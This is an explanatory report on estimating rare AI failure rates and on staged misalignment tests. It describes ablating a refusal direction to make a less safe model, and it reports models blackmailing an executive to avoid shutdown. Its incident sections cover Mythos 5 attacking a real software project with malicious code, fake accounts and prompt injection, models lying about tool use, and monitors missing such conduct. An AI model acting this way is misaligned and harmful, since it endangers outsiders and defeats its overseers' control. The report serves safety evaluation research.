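Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They make a less safe version of the model, sample answers from it, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If $p(x)$ is the original model's probability of writing answer $x$, $q(x)$ is the less safe version's, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

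$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose there is only one possible harmful answer. The original model gives it once in 10,000 attempts, and the less safe version gives it half the time. Each harmful sample from the less safe version then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples from that version will be harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, or 1 in 10,000.

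The less safe version has to write the harmful answers that the original model might really give. Angell and colleagues build it as follows:

1. Compare the model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. The difference is a direction associated with refusing.
2. Remove part of this direction while the model writes, so that it refuses less often.
3. Bring the result closer to the original, either by blending the two models' word probabilities or by letting the original model take over after the first few words.
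4. Try different combinations of these settings on 10% of the requests, and keep the one that best matches the harmful answers the original model would give.

On the StrongREJECT requests, 500 to 1,000 samples from the less safe version gave about the same estimates as 10,000 from the original. The claim that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples is based on this result. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts, and it helped most when the behaviour was rare.

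The comparison is a weak check on the rarest cases. If the true probability of failure is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 direct samples will contain no failures. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which direct sampling found none. One of their estimates is $5\times10^{-12}$, which is too small to confirm by direct sampling.

### Why the saving isn't larger

In the example with one harmful answer, direct sampling would need about 5 million answers to match the precision of those 500. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that shows why real savings are smaller. For $N$ samples, the variance of the estimate relative to the square of the true probability $\mu$ is

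$$\frac{\text{Var}(\hat\mu)}{\mu^2}=\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r}+\frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the share of the less safe version's answers that are harmful. The term $\chi^2$ is zero if this version makes every harmful answer more likely by the same factor, and it grows as the factors become more uneven. In practice, a model can give the same harmful information in many ways, and steering makes some far more likely than others. Small differences also multiply, because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its words.

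Uneven weights can make an estimate look precise when it is wrong. Suppose a model can cause harm by two routes, with probabilities of 1 in a million and 9 in a million. The less safe version takes the first route half the time but is no more likely than the original to take the second. In more than 99% of tests with 1,000 samples, the second route never appears, and the estimate is about 1 in a million when the true rate is 10 in a million. When the second route does appear, the estimate is about 100 times too high. The method is correct on average, but a single run would almost certainly give an underestimate that looks precise.

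Yang and colleagues try to avoid this by training the less safe version instead of steering it, and penalising it when it concentrates on a few routes. Their method needs no examples of the failure. The training signal can be a step that the failure requires, such as issuing a delete command when the failure is an agent destroying important data. For events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included. These were simple events, such as whether certain words appear in a text, and the larger of the two models had only 2.6 billion parameters. The result therefore shows that the statistical method works at such low probabilities, but not yet that it works for complex failures of a leading model.

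### New wordings and new prompts

An accurate estimate for one prompt often does not hold for a reworded version of the same request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more likely to elicit harmful answers. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's probability rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most effective wording. Direct sampling on 100 of the requests confirmed the general pattern. When sampled 100 times per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of their riskiest rewordings.

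The researchers then tested whether estimates on some prompts predict the risk on others. If a share $F(\tau)$ of prompts have an elicitation probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that $n$ new prompts include at least one above $\tau$ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n$$

Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings, and the formula predicted the risk on the other 70% well.

This was a fairly easy test of deployment risk. Because the split was random, nearly every request had rewordings in both groups, so the new prompts contained new wordings but hardly any new requests. The researchers also used the observed distribution without extending its tail, so the formula gives no risk above the highest elicitation probability in the test. Predicting risk in a much larger deployment would require something like the straight-line forecast, and Angell and colleagues suggest their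 estimates could supply its inputs.

### Estimates without a less safe model

Importance sampling with a modified model requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers usually lack for the leading models. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt a method from statistical physics that can work with nothing but the model's answers. They choose a measurable property $\phi$ of the text and define a tilted distribution in which unusual values are more common:

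$$p_\lambda(x)\propto e^{-\lambda\phi(x)}\,p(x)$$

They sample from it using Markov chain Monte Carlo. Each proposed move cuts an answer at a random point and has the model generate a new ending. They repeat this with tilts of different strengths and combine the runs to recover the original probabilities.

They applied this to a small model that writes children's stories and asked how often it produces text that is very hard to read. With about the same number of generated words as direct sampling, the method measured probabilities orders of magnitude lower. It also found a strange failure in which the model repeated one syllable dozens of times and still assigned the text a fairly high probability. The paper doesn't test safety failures, for which a gradual measure may be hard to find because, for example, an agent either deletes a database or doesn't. When Yang and colleagues tried this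 method on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, it found none, though they were comparing it with a rival method they had developed.

Other methods divide the problem into stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method named RareTrap. It sets a series of increasingly severe thresholds and estimates how often the model passes each one after reaching the one before. If one sample in ten passes at each of six stages, the final probability is $0.1^6$, or one in a million, but the tester never has to estimate a probability below one in ten. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) keeps the original model and shifts sampling towards the most informative unfinished answers.

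### When the prompts vary instead of the answers

In earlier work, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, estimated a different quantity. This was the probability that a model would produce a particular token (a word or part of one) next when given a random input. The researchers removed all randomness from the model's answers, so only the input varied. The true probabilities ranged from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-5}$, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so direct sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

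ARC compared importance sampling over inputs with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling favours inputs that push the model towards the chosen token, while activation extrapolation does not involve searching for failures. In the best version of activation extrapolation, the tester runs the model on ordinary inputs, splits the internal activations from each run into two parts, and combines each first part with every second part. 1,000 runs therefore give a million combinations, some of which may produce the token. This recombination is valid only if the two parts are independent.

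Importance sampling gave better estimates in these experiments, but it needs to find at least one input that causes the failure. ARC gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a number made by scrambling its input. No search could find an input that produces a chosen hash, yet the probability of getting that hash is easy to calculate if one treats the output as random. A model that misbehaves only after a secret signal could present the same difficulty. The experiments were far simpler, with small models, single-token outputs and inputs made of independently chosen tokens.

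Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to this setting and found that the best method depends on how heavily each kind of error is penalised. Searches over inputs often estimated zero for the rarest tokens, while ARC's recombination method tended to overestimate. Their own method, which works through stages inside the model's activations, was less biased and often did better when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because of its upward bias, so a developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer it.

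### The worst of n prompts

These methods connect average-case and worst-case evaluation by estimating how bad the worst of $n$ prompts from a stated distribution is likely to be. At $n=2$, $Q_p(n)$ is the median elicitation probability, and as $n$ grows, it approaches the highest elicitation probability in the distribution. The value of $n$ is easier to choose than the $q$ of the $q$-norm, because an operator can often estimate how many prompts a service will receive.

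An unrestricted search would give a different answer. Jones and colleagues note that optimising a prompt can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss others by searching in the wrong place. In the forecast above, the worst prompt's failure rate approaches 100% as the number of prompts grows without limit, but an operator who expects 100,000 prompts should plan for the worst of them to fail about 2% of the time.

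The distribution can include harmful requests. The misuse prompts that Jones and colleagues used were all attempts to obtain dangerous information, so their forecasts describe many attackers who each try something similar. For a single attacker who optimises a prompt against the model, the result of an unrestricted search is still the better guide. Most published checks also cover deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion requires a million-fold extrapolation, and nobody has yet measured how accurate the forecasts are at that scale.

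## From test results to failure rates in real use

A test result shows how a model behaves on the test inputs. To estimate the risk in real use, an operator also has to know how often such inputs arrive, how often other safeguards catch the failure, and how much harm an uncaught failure causes.

### Why a higher success rate can mean a lower risk

Suppose a system receives several kinds of input, such as ordinary questions and various types of attack. The expected harm per day is the sum over all of them:

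$$H=\sum_k N_k\,a_k\,(1-c_k)\,h_k$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of inputs of kind $k$ per day, $a_k$ is the share on which the model fails, $c_k$ is the share of those failures that other safeguards catch, and $h_k$ is the average harm from a failure that gets through. Of these four quantities, an attack success rate provides only $a_k$, and only if the test matched real conditions, including the number of attempts.

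Suppose a library runs a chatbot that answers questions about its services, and a company runs an agent that pays invoices it receives by email.

| | Library chatbot | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per day | 50 | 200 |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 1% |
| Share of successes that other safeguards miss | 50% | 20% |
| Harmful outcomes per day | 10 | 0.4 |
| Average cost of each | $20 | $5,000 |
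| Expected cost per day | $200 | $2,000 |

The chatbot's attack success rate is 40 times as high as the agent's, but its expected cost is a tenth as high. If the company required staff to approve unusual payments, and this raised the share of successful attacks it caught from 80% to 98%, the agent's expected cost would fall to $200 a day, the same as the chatbot's, without any change to the model.

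The terms in the formula depend on one another. A filter that catches 80% of all attacks may catch far fewer of those that beat the model, because a disguise that gets past the model may also get past the filter. So $c_k$ has to be measured on attacks that beat the model. Attackers also make more attempts once they learn that an attack works and is profitable. Finally, expected cost doesn't measure the size of the worst loss. An agent that loses $2 million once in 1,000 days also costs $2,000 a day on average.

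Published attack tests often cover the model alone. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra without the classifiers and other safeguards in its products, and notes that the results measure only one layer of protection. The other layers vary in how much protection they add. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 operating a computer, they stopped only about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded within 200 attempts. Successful attacks also vary in how much harm they cause, and a jailbreak that gets the model to comply but produces nothing useful may cause none.

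### Hard prompts and real failure rates

For ordinary use, the term $a_k$ is the average failure rate on real traffic, but developers usually test on harder material. One of OpenAI's test sets, Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations chosen because earlier models had answered them badly. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) gives GPT-5.4's failure rates on this set and in real ChatGPT conversations.

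| Type of failure | Hard prompts | Real use, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

No single factor converts one column to the other. The rate on hard prompts is about 60 times the rate in real use for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for violence. A developer who relied on the hard prompts would work on violence before sexual content, although failures involving sexual content were eight times as common in real use. The hard prompts also did not reveal failures involving extremism. At a rate of 4.6 per 100,000, a service that sends ten million replies a day would send 460 such replies daily.

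These prompts came from real conversations, so they should resemble ordinary use more closely than the benchmarks that Kaur compared with real chats. But selecting the difficult ones was enough to make the failure rates in the test unrepresentative of those in real use.

### Replaying real conversations through a new model

Williams and colleagues' alternative, Deployment Simulation, takes its inputs from a uniform sample of recent traffic:

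1. Pick random user messages from conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that point.
2. Delete the current model's reply and have the new model write one.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a grading model count the known kinds, and record the rates as forecasts.
5. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare.

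This is average-case evaluation with real traffic as the input distribution. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series. Roughly 700,000 of them were with GPT-5.4 and were used mainly to check the forecasts. The forecasts covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed content and lies about using tools.

The researchers filed their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed their main forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before they looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

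A developer's simplest question is whether a given failure will become more or less common. The next table shows how many times each method predicted this correctly. It pools the three releases and covers only the types of failure that the hard prompts also test.

| Actual change in the rate | Deployment Simulation | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
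| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 (57%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| All | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

Williams and colleagues emphasise the first row, because large changes matter most. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change by a large factor, so the last row is a better guide to how far a developer can trust a forecast. Only four of the 13 cases in the first row come from the blind forecasts. The hard prompts got six of the 13 wrong. Three of those six were in the extremism category, where the hard prompts showed no change because the models' failure rate on them was always zero. Without extremism, the hard prompts got seven out of ten right and the other method got nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

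### How large the errors were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5 over the three releases. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. Some forecasts were much less accurate. These are four of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

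| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. It also predicted that fabricated facts would become half as common, but they increased. Its forecast was too low by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

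For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted rates about as well as assuming that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Many rates had barely changed, and for those the simulation's errors made it less accurate than assuming no change. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation was closer in eight.

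The simulation also beat estimates based on the hard prompts in six of nine categories. The count was eight before the researchers corrected an error that had weakened those estimates. They made the correction after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the final comparison as confirmatory.

To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, apart from chance. The gaps between the replayed and real rates explained most of the largest errors, and changes in what users asked mattered less. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers think the gaps arose mainly because their software for generating replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since addressed.

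Later forecasts have been harder to check. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 system card that it couldn't fairly validate its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation so much.

The method can also find kinds of failure that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit detected it when the researchers later simulated that release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour and was obtained in hindsight.

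### Rare harms, attackers and agents

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A service with ten million messages a day would still have 50 failures a day at that rate. A simulation of a million conversations has a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the method with methods for estimating rare failures.

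The replayed conversations include attacks that people tried on the old model, but not the ones they will invent for the new one. The simulation also regenerates only one reply, so an attacker in the replay never gets to respond to it. The sample leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, use through OpenAI's API, and accounts that don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. An attacker might well prefer one of these.

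Agents are difficult to replay because their actions change the systems they work on. If an agent deleted a file last month, the tester can't safely run an unreleased model on the same system to see whether it does the same. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the result of each action. They gave the simulator the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past results and read-only access to some services. A judge model then compared each simulated run with the real one. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator worked without these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about what guessing would give.

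OpenAI has since used this approach to forecast how coding agents would behave inside the company. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. OpenAI warns that its employees use the model differently from its customers, so these figures don't directly measure the risk outside the company.

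Outside researchers can't see private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated their test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of older models. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower failure rate 63.9% of the time, only a little better than guessing. Old chats contain little work by agents, and Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that the errors were about 37 times as large for failures connected with that work, such as lying about tools, as for other failures.

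### When a test looks like a test

Replayed real conversations also have the advantage of not looking like a test. A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in real use. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in several ways. In one, a separate copy of the model read each transcript and judged whether it came from real use or a test. In another, a monitor searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

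| Source of the transcript | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% |

The first column shows whether the model can identify a test when asked. It often did so from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. But it doesn't necessarily reason about being tested while it works. The model identified every SWE-Bench transcript as a test, yet never mentioned an alignment test while solving the problems.

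Awareness can bias a result in either direction. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs when it takes the situation to be real. If it suspects an alignment test in three-quarters of runs and always behaves well in those, the measured rate is 5%. If it instead decides in three-quarters of runs that the people involved are fictional, and misbehaves in 60% of those, the measured rate is 50%. The general formula is

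$$p_{\text{measured}}=w\,p_{\text{aware}}+(1-w)\,p_{\text{unaware}}$$

where $w$ is the share of runs in which the model is aware. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, therefore track the two beliefs separately. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may misbehave more than it would in real use, while one that believes its alignment is under test may misbehave less.

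Testers can better address this by making the test harder to recognise than by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests for sabotage that models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment data. If testers only discard runs, the model may still have noticed the test in other runs without writing it down, and the remaining runs may differ in other ways, such as being easier.

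### Staged misbehaviour

Some failures are too rare or too serious to wait for in ordinary use, so testers construct situations likely to produce them. In the best-known example, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested 16 leading models as email agents in fictional companies. In one scenario, the agent learns from company email that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the agent down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

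Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived, and the researchers conceded much of this. They had deliberately left the models few ways to achieve their goals other than blackmail. They had also placed the important facts close together, which may have made blackmail look like the expected next step in a story. They knew of no case in which a deployed model had blackmailed anyone.

In the risk formula, the 96% is a value of $a_k$ for one very unusual kind of input. Its $N_k$ is probably tiny, since few agents will learn about their own shutdown and a useful secret at the same time. If the model took the scenario for fiction and was playing a part, the 96% is too high for a real situation with the same facts. However, some evidence in the study suggests the opposite. In a version where Opus 4 first had to consider whether the scenario was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of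 the runs in which it said the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. The model's own statements determined these groups, so the comparison doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference.

The ranking of models in staged tests might carry over to real use even if the failure rates don't. Sheahan and Carroll had a judge model look for any misaligned behaviour in 15 models' replies to ordinary WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, a tool that stages elaborate situations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked the models the same way in 53 of 55 pairs. Ordinary chats may reveal how a model would behave when much more is at stake. But Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more cautious explanation, which is that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or complying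 too readily. In that case, the agreement would be weak evidence about serious misbehaviour.

### A staged test that became real

In July 2026, a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates leading models, accidentally involved real targets. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately made the conditions permissive by allowing access to the open internet and turning off some safety filters. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 gave up on the simulated network and attacked a real software project run by someone unconnected to the test. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants with a prompt injection. The attack failed. Anthropic's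 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether better information would have stopped it. When a long-running agent's record becomes too large, the software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers produced such a summary from the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed wording that wrongly suggested the maintainer was fictional and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or implying that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 then resumed its work from the edited summary, with another model simulating the internet.

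The additions made no difference. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 out of 25 runs, so its true rate is at least 89% with 95% confidence. Adding another section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced this to 3 out of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 seems to have understood the information. When the researchers asked it directly, it needed about four additions to say more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. A test that only asks a model about right and wrong can therefore greatly understate how often it will misbehave during a long task. Most of the other models the researchers tested also continued the attack in some cases where they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person.

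However, the 100% rate comes from runs that began after Mythos 5 had planned the attack and was about to carry it out, so it doesn't show how often the model would get that far. In a separate replay that Anthropic ran from a particular point in the same record, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of runs and three other models did so in 0% to 13%, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

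### Whether newer models are safer

UK AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how widespread the behaviour is. In each one, the model has already failed several times and could attack someone outside the exercise instead. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
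| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The Claude models that Anthropic released after Mythos 5 (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5) hardly ever attacked. By contrast, the attack rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

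Both trends are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models considered it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether these models are better aligned or better at noticing tests. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its rate on a real network may be lower than 32%.

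A low attack rate doesn't always reflect restraint either. Opus 5's stated reason for not attacking was usually that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. For GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the stated reasons were mainly practical obstacles, such as trouble creating an account, and both might attack more often without those obstacles. Opus 4.8 also ran out of room for its record before the exercise ended in 153 of 200 runs.

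The failure rate also depends on the starting point. Opus 5 rarely began an attack of its own, but in UK AISI's replay of the incident, it often continued the one that Mythos 5 had prepared.

Tests on ordinary work can produce the opposite ranking. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra triggered about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In UK AISI's exercises, Astra attacked outsiders more than four times as often as Sol. Astra's belief that the exercises were fake may explain some of this, but the results needn't conflict. OpenAI's result is an average over routine tasks, while UK AISI's comes from a situation testers designed to make an attack tempting. A company that wants help with routine coding has more reason to rely on OpenAI's result, but one that plans to leave an agent alone with a difficult security task should worry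 about UK AISI's.

### What each side may conclude

People who find staged tests contrived are right that the rates don't predict how likely Mythos 5 is to attack someone during ordinary work. Its rate was 21% for any unsanctioned action in the original exercise, 60% for attacks in the simulated ones, and 100% once it was about to strike. Even the real incident took place with safeguards off, in a test that rewarded breaking into computers.

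The incident does undermine the stronger objection that models misbehave only because they can tell that nothing is at stake. Mythos 5 was acting on the real internet when it described a real person as fictional, and its reasons were poor. When the researchers questioned it later, it often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was staged, although many real programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model says it is in a simulation. They also cite an OpenAI measurement in which 0.76% of internal traffic showed signs of the model thinking it was in a simulation, although the work was real. At that rate, a million agent runs would include about 7,600 in which the model might treat real people as fictional.

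Defenders of staged tests can conclude that such failures are possible and that developers should fix them before the right circumstances arise, but not how common those circumstances are or how often a safeguard would intervene. The evidence so far on safeguards is not reassuring. In a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic found that a monitor it uses to review transcripts would probably have missed the misbehaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. If a monitor relies on the same bad reasoning that misled the model, the two will tend to fail together, and $c_k$ will be lowest for the failures where it matters most.
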